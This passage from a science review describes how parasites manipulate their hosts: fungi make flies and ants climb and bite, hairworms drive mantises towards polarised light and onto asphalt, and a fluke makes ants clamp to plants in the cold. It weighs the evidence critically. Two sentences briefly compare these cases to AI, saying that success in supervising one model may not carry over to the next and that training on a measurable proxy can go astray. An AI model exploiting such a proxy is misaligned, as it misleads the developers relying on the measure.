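To find out which parts of the fly the burst depends on, the researchers silenced neurons in 103 fly lines, a different set in each, and disabled or weakened genes in another 101. They infected the flies and measured how much extra walking each did before dying. Most changes made no detectable difference. Those with large effects often involved the fly's internal daily clock or the *pars intercerebralis*, a region at the top of the brain that releases hormones.

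Three different mutations in a central clock gene reduced the burst by at least 62%. The results for some clock neurons are confusing. Silencing many of the neurons in one small group, called DN1p, reduced the burst by about a quarter. But silencing the whole group by another method did not change the burst, and silencing a smaller part of the group made it larger. These neurons may have opposing effects that cancel out when all of them are silent.

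The clearest result came from a line with only about a dozen silenced neurons, nearly all in the *pars intercerebralis*. Silencing them cut the burst by 60%. These neurons run to the *corpora allata*, a pair of glands behind the brain that are the fly's only source of juvenile hormone. Destroying the glands by genetic means reduced the burst by 60% or 72%, depending on the method, and a drug that kills their cells reduced it by up to 70%.

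The researchers then artificially activated the neurons in flies that had never been exposed to the fungus. Activating the neurons that run to the glands raised the flies' average speed almost tenfold, and activating the clock neurons raised it nearly 29-fold. The fly therefore already has a pathway that can produce a burst of walking.

Elya and colleagues propose that the fungus activates this pathway, which releases juvenile hormone, and that the hormone makes the fly walk. The evidence is weakest for this last step. Two chemical mimics of the hormone failed to restore the burst in flies treated with the gland-killing drug, and one of them did not increase it in infected flies with intact glands. The researchers suspect that the hormone has to arrive in a sudden surge, or that the fungus breaks down the mimics. They also had not shown that juvenile hormone rises at the critical time because,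 as they explained in the published peer review, their chemical analysis was unsuited to detecting it.

Drug experiments are hard to interpret here because the drugs can also affect the fungus. Flies treated with fluvastatin, which blocks production of the hormone, seemed to lack the burst entirely, but they also died at odd times and released very few spores. Further tests suggested that the drug had harmed the fungus instead of acting on the fly's behaviour.

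### What a transfusion of blood can do

The researchers next wanted to examine flies during the burst, which lasts only a few hours and is hard to see by eye. They trained a program to recognise it from a fly's position, its speed and the time of day. The program emailed them when a fly's burst began, and in tests 97% of the flies it picked out were infected and dying.

The fungus had destroyed most of the abdominal organs in these flies, yet they appeared to walk normally. The hormone glands and the neurons leading to them looked intact. Fungal cells had entered the brain, and 27% to 41% of them were in the region that contains the *pars intercerebralis*. Very few were in the central complex, the main brain target of the jewel wasp's venom. The cells' position suggests that they may help cause the burst, but they had been there for at least a day before it began, so their arrival cannot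 be the trigger.

The blood of flies in the burst also contained several compounds that were scarcer or absent in infected flies not yet in the burst. Elya and colleagues injected blood from female flies in the burst into healthy males. About an hour and a half later, these males had walked 37% further than males that received blood from infected females not yet in the burst. In a second experiment, with recipients that had been exposed to the fungus, the difference was 44%.

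This is good but not overwhelming evidence that something in the blood increases walking. The effect was much smaller than the natural burst, perhaps because the researchers could transfer only a tiny amount of blood, which the recipient's own blood then diluted. They tested each time point separately, and the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, only modestly below the usual threshold. They measured distance walked, so the experiment does not show that the recipients climbed.

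The transfusion may also show how much the effect depends on the fungus being in the brain. Exposure to the fungus makes the barrier between a fly's blood and its brain leakier, which could let fungal chemicals through. But the healthy males responded too, even though they had no fungus in their brains and no infection to weaken the barrier. One of the journal's reviewers asked whether this means the leakiness is unimportant, but it may still strengthen the effect in infected flies.

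Nobody has yet identified the active substance. It could be an effector, a molecule released by a parasite that acts on the host's cells, or the fly could produce it in response to the infection. In The Transmitter's interview *Mind control in zombie flies*, Carolyn Elya said her laboratory was still looking for the molecules that drive the behaviour.

### The fungus keeps its own time

Torres Ulloa, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence that Entomophthora muscae controls the timing of host death*, found that the fly's clock does not set the hour of death, even though the burst depends on the fly's clock genes. Flies moved to constant darkness within three days of infection died in waves about 21 hours apart, while a healthy fruit fly's clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours in the dark. Infected mutant flies whose clocks ran on 17-hour or 30-hour cycles, or did not work at all, died on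 much the same schedule as normal flies.

When the researchers shifted the hours of light on the fourth day, the time of death shifted too, even in flies that could not detect the dim light. The fungus itself can probably detect the light. When grown in a dish without a fly, it switched 57 of its genes on and off in a daily rhythm, in darkness as well as in alternating light and dark. Most of these genes peaked around sunset.

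The fungus seems to use its own clock to set the timing and the fly's clock neurons to produce the movement. Its clock lets the fungus respond to conditions outside the fly, but there is no sign that it monitors what the fly is doing. In one mutant strain, flies had virtually no final burst of walking, and the fungus still killed them, though at more variable times. The mutation damages a light-sensing gene, but flies that lack this gene still have the burst, so something else about the strain may explain why the burst was missing.

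Torres Ulloa and colleagues also found that the fungus depends on light much earlier. Only 9% of exposed flies kept in constant darkness died of the infection, compared with 54% to 66% of those that had at least one day with normal hours of light. Light on the first day was enough, while light only on a later day had little effect.

### Why so many parasites produce climbing

Summit disease has evolved many times. Masoudi and colleagues list viruses, several groups of fungi and a parasitic flatworm among its causes, and ants, beetles, crickets, caterpillars and flies among its victims. The chemical mechanisms differ widely, even between closely related baculoviruses.

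Elya and colleagues suggest that one reason this kind of manipulation might evolve so readily is that it may be easier for a parasite to affect general activity than the particular circuits that tell an insect which way is up. Insects walk more in several of these infections, including those caused by baculoviruses. The clock may be a convenient target for the same reason. Strains of *E. muscae* infect many kinds of fly, and the circuits that drive walking could differ between species, but all flies have a clock that influences when they move.

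Because the trigger is so simple, it is harder to tell manipulation from a by-product. A burst of walking is weak evidence of manipulation under Poulin's test of complexity (section one). The timing is better evidence, because a fly that dies at sunset releases most of its spores overnight, when the air is cool, damp and still and no sunlight can damage them. Torres Ulloa and colleagues think these conditions are the most likely reason that flies die at sunset.

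The benefit of height is less certain for the fungus than for the virus. A raised corpse can scatter spores more widely, but it is easier for predators to find. A bird that eats an infected caterpillar may spread the virus, whereas *Parasitism by Entomopathogenic Fungi and Insect Host Defense Strategies* treats predation as a drawback that makes the advantage to the fungus uncertain. The fruit fly experiments measured how the insects moved and when they died, but not how many new flies a corpse infects at different heights.

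## The zombie-ant fungus: control that works only in its own hosts

*Ophiocordyceps* fungi make an infected ant leave its colony, wander, climb a plant and bite into it so firmly that the body stays there after death. A stalk then grows from the back of the ant's head and releases spores onto the ground, where other ants forage. The name *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* covers a group of closely related species, many still undescribed, that mostly infect carpenter ants (*Camponotus*) and their relatives. Biologists have long suspected that each fungal species can control only one kind of ant.

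### From the nest to the bite

Infection begins when a spore sticks to a foraging ant and the fungus bores through its skin. *The First of Us* (Beckerson, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes four later stages. The ant communicates less with its nestmates, stops foraging and leaves the nest, climbs nearby vegetation, and finally bites.

Ants quickly remove their dead, so a fungus that killed its host inside the nest would have no time to grow a stalk. Beckerson and colleagues think leaving the nest also helps the fungus escape attack by nestmates while the ant is alive. The evidence on this is mixed. Sola Gracia (2018) watched 1,240 hours of video of the carpenter ant *Camponotus castaneus* and found that colonies did not remove infected workers. But Will, Das and colleagues (2020) report in *Genetic Underpinnings of Host Manipulation by Ophiocordyceps* that, in their laboratory infections,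 ants began to patrol aggressively and clear away dead and dying nestmates after two weeks, and the researchers had to move the healthy ants out.

*Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes the last hours of infected *Camponotus leonardi* ants in a Thai rainforest. This species nests about 20 metres up in the canopy, but the researchers found infected ants alone on low plants, always in the morning or around midday, wandering without any obvious direction. Convulsions often made the ants fall to the ground, and they always climbed up again. The researchers timed the bites of 16 ants, all of which bit around noon. At this site, infected ants bite into a vein on the underside of a leaf, usually about 25 centimetres above the soil, where conditions suit the fungus.

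Healthy ants of this species do not bite leaves. When Hughes and colleagues took 13 of them from a trail and put them on the ground, a spider caught one and the rest soon headed back up to the canopy. The researchers suggest that the convulsions keep infected ants from returning there. They found no support for the idea that the ants measure their distance from the ground. If they are right, repeated falls and a bite at a set time of day could put most ants at a suitable height without anything measuring it, much as the fly fungus relies on the fly's surroundings.

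The time of the bite varies more than the Thai observations suggest. In the laboratory, Will and colleagues saw Florida carpenter ants (*Camponotus floridanus*) clinging to plants only before dawn. Outdoors, they found four clinging to plants one to three hours after solar noon. Differences in light, temperature or humidity may explain the shift.

### Around the brain and into the muscles

By the time of the final behaviour, the fungus has filled much of the ant's head. When Will and colleagues sequenced RNA from the heads of live ants clinging to plants, 57% of the fragments matched the fungus's genome and 35% matched the ant's.

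Hughes and colleagues examined the heads of ten ants that were biting leaves. Fungal cells surrounded the brain and lay between the fibres of the jaw muscles, but the researchers saw none inside the brain or the fibres. A later team took much finer images. Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* describes how they cut infected ants into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices and trained a neural network to tell fungal cells from ant cells. Fungal cells were present in almost every part of the body and had joined into networks around the muscles. The researchers told NIGMS, a US medical research institute, that some of the cells had sent threads into the muscles. As in the earlier study, they found no fungal cells inside the brain.

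David Hughes, the senior author, compared the fungus to a puppeteer working the ant's muscles directly. The images don't establish this, because they show where the cells are but not what makes a muscle contract. Infected ants also use their jaws to clean their legs and antennae in the hours before they bite, and such precise movements would be hard to explain if the fungus had already taken over the muscles. Hughes also noted that the fungus may alter the brain chemically from outside, and suggested that it may preserve the brain so that the ant survives long enough to bite.

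There is better evidence that the fungus acts directly on muscle when the ant bites. In the ants that Hughes and colleagues examined, many jaw muscle fibres had stretched or come loose, and there were fewer of the structures that supply them with energy and calcium. This damage helps explain why the jaws stay locked after death. *Zombie ant death grip due to hypercontracted mandibular muscles* (2019) reports that infection also damages muscle cell membranes, but that this isn't specific to the death grip. It proposes that fungal structures penetrating the muscle, or tiny particles found nearby, may make the muscle contract too strongly.

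### The same fungus in four kinds of ant

In *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* (2014), de Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues tested whether a fungus could control ants that it does not infect in nature. The fungus came from South Carolina, where they had found many of its natural hosts, *Camponotus castaneus* and *C. americanus*, dead and attached to twigs. For comparison, they chose two other ants from the region: *C. pennsylvanicus*, which belongs to the same genus as the natural hosts, and *Formica dolosa*, a more distant relative with similar habits. They had found neither species infected in about 1,750 person-hours of fieldwork.

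The researchers injected fungal cells directly into the thorax so that an ant's skin could not keep the fungus out. They tested three groups of 40 workers from each species, 480 ants in all. In each group they injected ten ants with the fungus and ten with the same liquid without it, and left 20 untreated. The ants lived in cages with a dark nest and twigs to bite, on a daily cycle of light and temperature. The researchers checked them five times a day for 28 days.

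The researchers had to leave *F. dolosa* out of the analysis because it reacted badly to the injections. The fungus killed the other three species at similar rates, but only the two natural hosts bit twigs before they died. All the biting happened between 14 and 22 days after injection. The third species, *C. pennsylvanicus*, never bit twigs, although the researchers found fungal cells inside the dead ants.

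This is good evidence that a parasite can kill a host without being able to control it. But the fungus must grow out of a dead host to reproduce, and it did not grow out of any dead *C. pennsylvanicus*, while it did grow out of natural hosts that had survived at least nine days. The missing bite may therefore be one sign of a wider mismatch between the fungus and this ant, rather than a problem specific to the brain.

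The sample size also matters, because the researchers injected only 30 *C. pennsylvanicus* with the fungus. In the later experiment on Florida carpenter ants, Will and colleagues injected 63 and saw 11 manipulated. All 11 clung to plants with their legs, but only two also bit. If *C. pennsylvanicus* bit at that rate, two of 63, there would be nearly a 40% chance of seeing no bites among 30 ants. The comparison is therefore much stronger if biting was common in the two natural hosts.

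### What the fungus releases beside a brain

de Bekker and colleagues then looked for a chemical reason. They kept brains from all four species alive in dishes for three days, put a small piece of the fungus beside them, and used mass spectrometry to analyse the liquid. For each species, they looked for chemical signals that were stronger than in dishes with only fungus, only brains or only liquid. They found between 86 and 206 such signals per species. Between 69% and 85% of a species' signals did not appear on the list for any other.

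They concluded that the fungus responds differently to different brains, but their list of signals changed considerably when they repeated the experiment. The first run with *C. castaneus* brains gave 170 signals and the second gave 258, with only 56 in common, so about two-thirds of the first list did not reappear. The second run had an extra control, jaw muscle, which may explain part of the difference. The 56 repeated signals are better evidence, and 73% of them were absent from the other species' lists. But the researchers tested each of the other species only once, so a signal could be missing from those lists because it narrowly failed the statistical test.

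It is also unclear which compounds came from the fungus, since some could have leaked from brain cells that the fungus was damaging. The researchers identified two candidates, guanidinobutyric acid and a sphingosine, both of which animal cells also contain. They injected both compounds into *C. castaneus*, separately and together, at a range of doses. None of the ants behaved as infected ants do, though the researchers tried each dose on only two ants.

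More fundamentally, the experiment cannot link any compound to biting. The fungus also produced a distinctive set of signals beside the brains of *C. pennsylvanicus*, a species it failed to manipulate. And because the experiment used isolated brains, it could not show whether the fungus would change an ant's behavior.

### One fungus on eight kinds of ant

A field study in Taiwan found a fungus with a much wider range of hosts. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, searched plants in one forest for dead ants with fungus growing on them. They found eight ant species from two genera, all attached by the same death grip. Analysis of two genes together suggested that a single species of fungus had infected them all, although one of the genes alone pointed to three species.

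They had too few ants of one species, *Polyrhachis dives*, to analyse further. For the other seven, they recorded how high each ant had died and whether the fungus went on to form spore-producing structures.

| Ant | Dead ants found | Average height (cm) | Ants with spore-producing structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polyrhachis mesota* | 119 | 123 | 32.7% |
| *Polyrhachis wolfi* | 41 | 170 | 29.3% |
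| *Polyrhachis vigilans* | 39 | 177 | 10.3% |
| *Polyrhachis latona* | 39 | 174 | 25.6% |
| *Polyrhachis debilis* | 19 | 132 | 15.8% |
| *Polyrhachis illaudata* | 18 | 178 | 16.7% |
| *Camponotus punctatissimus* | 6 | 185 | 0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the fungus faces a trade-off, in which it can infect a wider range of hosts but reproduces less well on most of them. The results are consistent with this, but the fungus did almost as well on *P. wolfi* as on its main host, *P. mesota*, and six ants are too few to conclude much about *C. punctatissimus*.

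The survey contradicts a strict rule of one fungus species for each ant species, but it cannot show how often control succeeds, because the researchers looked only for ants that had died on plants. They would have missed any infected ant that died in the nest or on the ground. The fungus could therefore fail to control most of the *C. punctatissimus* it infects and still appear to control every one that the researchers found.

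How closely ants are related also poorly predicts which ones a fungus can control. The South Carolina fungus failed to control an ant from the same genus as its hosts, but the Taiwanese fungus controlled ants from two genera. *Zombie-ant fungi from western Mexico* (2025) adds six species to the group and reports an association with turtle ants (*Cephalotes*), which are only distantly related to carpenter ants. Supervisors of AI may likewise find that success with one model doesn't predict success with the next.

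### A peptide that dulls the sense of smell

Beckerson and colleagues identified what they describe as the first *Ophiocordyceps* effector with a demonstrated effect on behaviour. They started with proteins probably secreted by the fungus that infects Florida carpenter ants, and looked for genes that were much more active while infected ants climbed than when the fungus grew in a dish. One gene, which encodes a small peptide, was about 350 times as active. Related fungi, including one that infects caterpillars, have similar genes.

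To find out what the peptide binds to, the researchers used yeast cells that grow only if two chosen proteins stick together. They tested the peptide against large collections of proteins from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny nematode worm whose genetics biologists know well. The peptide bound two scramblases, proteins that move fat molecules from one side of a cell membrane to the other. Studies in mice and flies suggest that scramblases also help neurons release neurotransmitters. Florida carpenter ants have three scramblases, and in further yeast tests the peptide bound only one.

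The researchers then fed some worms bacteria that made the peptide and engineered others to make it themselves. Both groups crawled with shallower body bends. Worms with less of the scramblase, or none, also seemed to bend less, but that difference was not statistically significant. The worm experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the peptide affects movement than that it does so by blocking the scramblase.

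The researchers injected ants with the peptide or used RNA to suppress their scramblase gene. Both treatments made ants spend more time near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels insects, so the ants had probably lost some of their sense of smell. Ants injected with the peptide also touched nestmates less with their antennae and clustered less in the nest. Some attacked nestmates, but the researchers noticed this while preparing the tests and did not measure it.

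These effects resemble the first stage of the infection, when ants communicate less, even though the researchers picked out the gene because it was so active during climbing, which comes later. They suggest, but did not test, that an ant with a poor sense of smell may rely more on sight and so be easier for light to guide upwards. They report no climbing or biting in the injected ants and detected no change in how the ants moved, although their method was less sensitive than the one they used for worms. They also did not delete the gene from the fungus to see whether infected ants would keep their sense of smell. Other researchers did run a deletion test of this kind on *egt* in caterpillar viruses.

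One peptide seems to account for part of one stage. Will and colleagues predicted 271 small secreted proteins from the same fungus's genome, and most resemble nothing with a known function. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target* reports a computer analysis in which 16 *Ophiocordyceps* proteins and peptides appeared able to bind 33 ant receptors, including those for dopamine and serotonin. Both results are predictions, but they suggest that the full behavioral sequence depends on many molecules.

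### Bite marks 48 million years old

The oldest evidence of the behaviour is a set of bite marks on fossil leaves about 48 million years old. The marks resemble the scars that infected ants leave today, which Lin and colleagues describe as dumbbell-shaped and centred on a vein.

The fungi are much older than these marks. Novataxa's *Cretaceous Entomopathogenic Fungi illuminate the early Evolution of Insect–fungal Associations* (2025) describes two fungi similar to *Ophiocordyceps* in amber about 99 million years old, one on a fly and the other on an ant pupa. Because a pupa cannot walk, the find is evidence that such fungi infected ants by then, but not that they steered them. Xinhua reports that the same research used genetic data from 120 living species to date the origin of *Ophiocordyceps* to about 130 million years ago. These dates are for whole lineages, and any living pair of ant and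 fungus is probably much younger.

That much time would allow natural selection to adapt the fungus's control to both the host and its surroundings. Infected ants mostly bite leaves in tropical forests, but they bite twigs in temperate forests, where leaves fall before the fungus has finished developing. Lin and colleagues cite work suggesting that leaf biting came first and that twig biting evolved separately in different temperate regions.

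The fungi's genes also suggest that different lineages evolved different ways of controlling ants. In *Ant-infecting Ophiocordyceps genomes reveal a high diversity of potential behavioral manipulation genes*, de Bekker, Ohm and colleagues (2017) compared five ant-infecting species with 18 other fungi. Of the 6,672 groups of related genes that occurred only in the ant-infecting species, about 91% were each found in a single species, and only four were found in all five.

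Yet when the researchers looked in one species at 547 genes whose activity rose during biting and fell afterwards, they found that most had counterparts in fungi that do not infect insects. Control may therefore depend more on new combinations of old genes than on genes that evolved specially for it. One gene that may help control the ant codes for a toxin and became more than 3,000 times as active during biting. But a Brazilian *Ophiocordyceps* whose host ants die in the leaf litter without biting also has a version of this gene, so having the gene is not enough to produce the bite.

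## Hairworms and lancet flukes: behaviour triggered by light and temperature

Hairworms grow up inside insects but mate and lay their eggs in water. The larvae hatch at the bottom of a stream or pond, where young aquatic insects such as mayflies swallow them. They survive as cysts while the mayfly turns into a winged adult and flies ashore. If a cricket or mantis eats the mayfly, the larva grows into a long, thin worm inside its new host. *Comparative genomics of parasitoid lifestyle as exemplified by Mermithidae and Nematomorpha* (Kirangwa, Bednarski and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adult hairworm doesn't feed but lives on reserves it built up inside the host. It would dry out on land, so the host has to bring it to water.

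Some hosts drown, while others climb out alive after the worm has left. *Genomic insights into kin selection and developmental conflict in co-occurring hairworm parasites* (Dowle, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the literature has sometimes exaggerated how extreme the behaviour is. It also reports that hairworms often share a host. Of 23 infected cave wētā (wingless relatives of crickets) from one site in New Zealand, ten held between two and nine worms, and worms in the same host could differ in age. When a mature worm gets the host into water, any immature worm inside probably dies. An immature worm would therefore benefit from keeping the host out of the water until it matures, but nobody knows whether it can.

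### Light, wandering or thirst

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how infected insects end up in water. The first is that they move towards the light it reflects. Light usually vibrates in many directions at once, but light reflected from a smooth, flat surface vibrates mostly horizontally. Many insects can see this horizontally polarised light. The second is that they wander erratically until they come across water and then go in, whereas a healthy insect would stay out. The third is that they are thirsty. In 2003, Thomas and colleagues found that the brains of infected crickets contained less taurine, a molecule that helps protect the brain when the body's water balance changes. This suggested that the worm might dry out its host or make it behave as if it were dry.

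*Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the thirst explanation in house crickets. It compared crickets carrying the hairworm *Paragordius varius* with uninfected crickets that had gone 48 hours without water. Each cricket explored a Y-shaped maze with metre-long arms and a trough at the end of each branch, but only one trough held water. Neither group chose the branch with water more often than expected by chance.

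Among crickets that reached the water, both infected and thirsty ones were more likely than their controls to react to it. The thirsty crickets put their heads in for several seconds and were no more likely than controls to get in, whereas the infected crickets that reacted all went in completely. A worm that merely made its host thirsty should make it drink, so this is good evidence against thirst as the main cause.

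The evidence from the crickets' blood is weaker. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins and dehydration changed 17, with none in common. But the researchers detected 134 proteins in one set of samples and 388 in the other, and they could have found an overlap only among proteins detected in both. A worm might also act on neurons involved in thirst without changing the blood.

These results fit the wandering explanation fairly well, because infected crickets entered water when they reached it but did not head towards it. The maze did not offer polarised light as a cue, so the results provide little evidence about its role. House crickets may not be a natural host of this worm, and the mechanism may differ between hosts, since a mantis in a tree has to find water from a distance while a cricket on the ground can walk into it by accident.

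Mermithids, a family of roundworms in a different phylum from hairworms, also need to emerge from their hosts in water or wet ground. Thirst may matter more in some mermithid infections. One species makes the blood of its sandhopper host more concentrated, and the sandhopper burrows down to waterlogged sand.

Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, measured gene activity in another mermithid, *Mermis nigrescens*, and in the earwigs it infects by sequencing RNA from whole worms and earwig heads at several stages. Only six earwig genes changed in activity between early and late infection, but 233 changed between late infection and the worm's emergence in water. In the worms, 1,414 genes changed over that same interval. Three earwig genes whose activity peaked at emergence help cells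 respond to signals, and one of them affects movement in mice. The researchers had noticed that earwigs walk more at this stage.

The study had only three or four animals per stage, and the link to signalling appeared only after the researchers dropped the correction for multiple comparisons. They also froze each earwig when a worm was already emerging from it, so the wound or the soaking could have caused some of the changes. The earwigs entered a small pool in darkness while the researchers watched under a red lamp. Many insects see red light poorly, so these earwigs probably did not rely on polarised reflections.

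### Mantis-like genes in a hairworm

A worm could influence its host's nervous system by producing molecules that resemble the host's own. RIKEN's *Stolen genes allow parasitic control of behavior* (2023) describes a study led by Tappei Mishina that found many candidate molecules in hairworms from mantises. According to BioMed Central's *Horizontal gene transfer explains the origin of parasite molecules* (2023), the team held wild mantises in water and assumed that manipulation was under way if worms emerged. The team used immature worms that stayed inside to represent the stage before manipulation, and worms kept for several days after emerging to represent the stage after it.

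More than 3,000 worm genes were more active during manipulation, and about 1,500 were less active. Gene activity in the mantises' brains looked the same as in uninfected mantises. The team concluded that the worms act on the host with proteins they make themselves. The mantises' brains could still have changed in other ways, since neurons can change how they fire without changing which genes they use.

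About 1,400 of the worm's genes closely matched mantis genes but were missing or very different in hairworms that do not live in mantises. Some have roles in neuromodulation, daily rhythms or attraction to light. Mishina and his colleagues think that the worms' ancestors acquired these genes from mantises on many separate occasions through horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between species. Such transfer is common in bacteria but rare between animals. The baculovirus gene *egt* probably also came from insects in this way (section three).

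Other biologists thought the claim premature. Scientific American's *How a Parasitic Worm Forces Praying Mantises to Drown Themselves* quotes two, Etienne Danchin and Julie Dunning Hotopp, who wanted to see the genes in the worm's genome first. The team had sequenced RNA from worms that had been living inside mantises, so some of it may have been mantis RNA. Contamination would also explain why the genes were missing from hairworms that live in other insects, but it less easily explains why many of the genes were more active during manipulation than before it, when the worms were also inside a mantis. A news story in Science (2023) also raises the possibility that genes moved from worms to mantises.

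The team had also misidentified its worms. De Vivo (2026), in *Open Data and Bioinformatics Reveal Species Misidentification in Chordodes (Phylum Nematomorpha)*, checked the species of all 19 worms with a gene commonly used for identification. The team had labelled them *Chordodes fukuii*, but eight matched *C. formosanus* and eleven matched *C. japonensis*. De Vivo thinks the original results still stand, because the worms' gene activity grouped them by stage of infection. By June 2026, the main public database held 13 hairworm genomes, but apparently none from *Chordodes*, and De Vivo calls for a genome from that genus.

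Work on a fungus gnat shows how a genome could help test for gene transfer in hairworms. *Massive inter-animal horizontal gene transfer contributes to stress tolerance* examines 1,517 gnat genes that seem to have come from other species. An independently sequenced gnat genome contained intact versions of 1,455 of them. More than three-quarters also appeared at least once on the same continuous stretch of DNA as an ordinary fly gene, which contamination would not easily produce. Transfer on this scale can happen, but the evidence for it in hairworms is much weaker, and no one has shown that any of the hairworms' mantis-like genes changes a mantis's behaviour.

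### How asphalt misleads infected mantises

The best evidence for the polarised-light explanation comes from mantises that live in trees. Obayashi and colleagues found in 2021 that *Hierodula patellifera* mantises infected with hairworms move towards horizontally polarised light. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (2024), Sawada, Sato and colleagues investigated how well this response serves the worm and whether it also brings mantises onto roads.

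The degree of polarisation is the percentage of light that is polarised. Deep, dark water reflects light that is more strongly polarised than light from shallow water over a pale bottom. The difference matters to hairworms because their offspring die if the water dries up before the aquatic insects carrying them have left it. Sawada and colleagues measured 30 bodies of water in hairworm habitat and found that the degree of polarisation averaged 38.1% for permanent water and 12.7% for water that sometimes dries up. The two kinds of water overlapped too much in brightness to be told apart that way.

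When the researchers offered infected mantises two polarised lights, the mantises more often approached the one with the higher degree of polarisation. The researchers also placed four pools in a greenhouse, with degrees of polarisation of 2%, 23%, 43% and 61%. Infected mantises entered the strongly polarising pools more often than the one at 2%. In nature, a body of water at 23% has about an even chance of being permanent. The pools seem to have differed in depth as well, so the test with lights better isolates the effect of polarisation.

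Asphalt is smooth and dark, like deep water. On roads near hairworm habitat, the degree of polarisation of reflected light averaged 30.2% and ranged from 15.8% to 57.0%, largely overlapping with the range for permanent water. Over 80% of the mantises collected from asphalt roads in Taiwan and Japan carried hairworms, compared with under 20% of those from trees. At two other Japanese sites, over 92% of the mantises from roads carried hairworms, but there were no mantises from trees for comparison. At a site in Osaka, the researchers found more than 100 dead worms along about 500 metres of road in each of two years.

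Taken at face value, the comparison means that the odds of being on a road rather than in a tree were at least 16 times as high for an infected mantis as for an uninfected one. But infected mantises might walk around more and so cross more roads, or stay on a road longer once they reach it. To test whether asphalt itself attracts them, the researchers laid one asphalt panel and three cement panels of different colours in a greenhouse. The asphalt's degree of polarisation was 30.7%, and the cement panels' ranged from 2.8% to 18.6%. Infected mantises walked on the asphalt more often than on any cement panel, which increased walking alone would not explain.

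Asphalt also differs from cement in texture, and perhaps in warmth and smell. The main results for the pools and panels cover only infected mantises, so these tests alone cannot show that infection causes the preference. There is good evidence that infected mantises go onto asphalt and that their worms die there, and somewhat weaker evidence that polarisation draws the mantises there. The researchers call asphalt a "potential" trap, partly because they do not know whether the deaths reduce the number of hairworms.

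The worm needs lasting water, but the mantis moves towards strongly polarised light, which is a proxy cue for it (section two). Freshwater hairworms have existed for at least 90 million years, and for nearly all of that time few large surfaces other than water would have reflected light in this way, so a worm would have gained very little from making its host also check that the surface was wet. Asphalt also reflects strongly polarised light, and nothing in the manipulation seems to correct the mistake once the mantis is on the road.

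Polarised light fails as a cue on asphalt even though it is quite precise. It distinguishes permanent water from water that dries up, which is harder than distinguishing water from land. But the attraction to it evolved among natural surfaces, and distinguishing those more precisely would not help a mantis recognise a road. A stronger attraction would probably bring more mantises onto the asphalt. Developers who train AI on a measurable substitute for what they want face a similar risk.

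Road builders accidentally separated the cue from the outcome here, and the mistake happens in the wild. With the jewel wasp's jelly pellets and the caterpillars lit from below, an experimenter had to separate the two.

### An ant that bites when it is cold

The lancet fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, is a flatworm that has to pass from an ant to a grazing mammal. Ants pick up the larvae by eating slime that infected snails leave behind. One larva lodges at the front of the subesophageal ganglion, which controls the mouthparts, and that larva alone is enough to change the ant's behaviour.

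In cool conditions, the infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto a petal or leaf vein. It stays there for hours without moving, feeding or defending itself, and a grazing animal may swallow it along with the plant. When the temperature rises, the ant lets go, climbs down and presumably returns to its nest. It repeats the cycle for the rest of the summer.

*Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* (Li, Goater and Wasmuth, 2026) puts the release point at about 18°C, a figure from a 2016 study by Botnevik and colleagues that compared the effects of temperature, light and humidity on infected ants. Temperature may also serve the fluke as a proxy, since biologists presume that grazing animals are more likely to swallow ants during the cooler hours.

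Li and colleagues found in the laboratory that a change of temperature was enough to make infected ants bite or let go, though not every ant responded. Infected ants stayed attached to their petals at 10°C and usually let go at 25°C. When they returned one batch of 57 infected ants to the cold, 38 bit again, but in a batch two days later only 1 of 13 did. Uninfected ants do not show this cycle of biting and release.

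The researchers compared the brains of infected and uninfected ants at four stages: just before the bite, during it, just after release, and some time later. Each of the 48 samples combined six brains. During the bite, infected brains contained nearly three times as much adenosine as uninfected brains kept in the same conditions. Adenosine dampens the activity of neurons and helps regulate sleep in insects. At 25°C, when infected ants had let go, their serotonin was 22% lower than in uninfected ants. Their tyramine, a relative of octopamine, was 16% lower, but this difference appeared only after the researchers removed two outlying samples. Dopamine levels did not differ.

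Li and colleagues conclude that the bite and the release have different chemical causes, and suggest that low serotonin and tyramine make ants linger on the plant after letting go. They also note that attached ants closely resemble wasps, bees and other insects that sleep on flowers at night. The fluke may therefore exploit a natural resting state, as researchers have suggested for the jewel wasp's venom.

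The adenosine could instead be a result of the bite. An ant that has contracted its jaw muscles for hours without eating might build up adenosine whatever caused it to bite, and Li and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also measured 85 molecules at four stages, so one or two differences as strong as this one could arise by chance. A more direct test would be to give adenosine to uninfected ants or to block its receptors in infected ones.

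### A feedback loop or a switch

In closed-loop control, the controller measures the system it controls and acts on what it measures. The fluke's control would be closed-loop only if the larva detected what the ant was doing and adjusted what it released in response. The fluke can look like a thermostat because the ant lets go when it gets warm, but the air temperature is a condition outside the ant. If the larva sensed only that temperature and adjusted what it released, it would be responding to outside conditions, much as the fly fungus responds to light.

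The larva may not need to sense anything. It could release the same substance all day, while the ant's neurons respond to it only in the cold. The ant's own senses and body chemistry would then turn the behaviour on and off, and the larva would have changed only what the ant does when it is cold. This is the simpler explanation, and the resemblance to ordinary sleep makes it more plausible. The chemical differences between the stages do not show whether it is correct, because they could arise either way.

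Disturbing the ant would better test whether the larva monitors the bite. Li and colleagues noticed that ants prodded into letting go stay on the plant for minutes or hours, and then some bite again while others leave. If the larva monitored the bite, it should bring nearly all of them back to the petal while the air stayed cool. The ants that left are weak evidence against this, because the observations were informal and the temperature may have changed. Researchers could repeat the test at a constant 10°C, and could disable the larva in some ants to see whether cold alone still makes them bite.

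## Toxoplasma: a single-celled parasite in the brains of mammals

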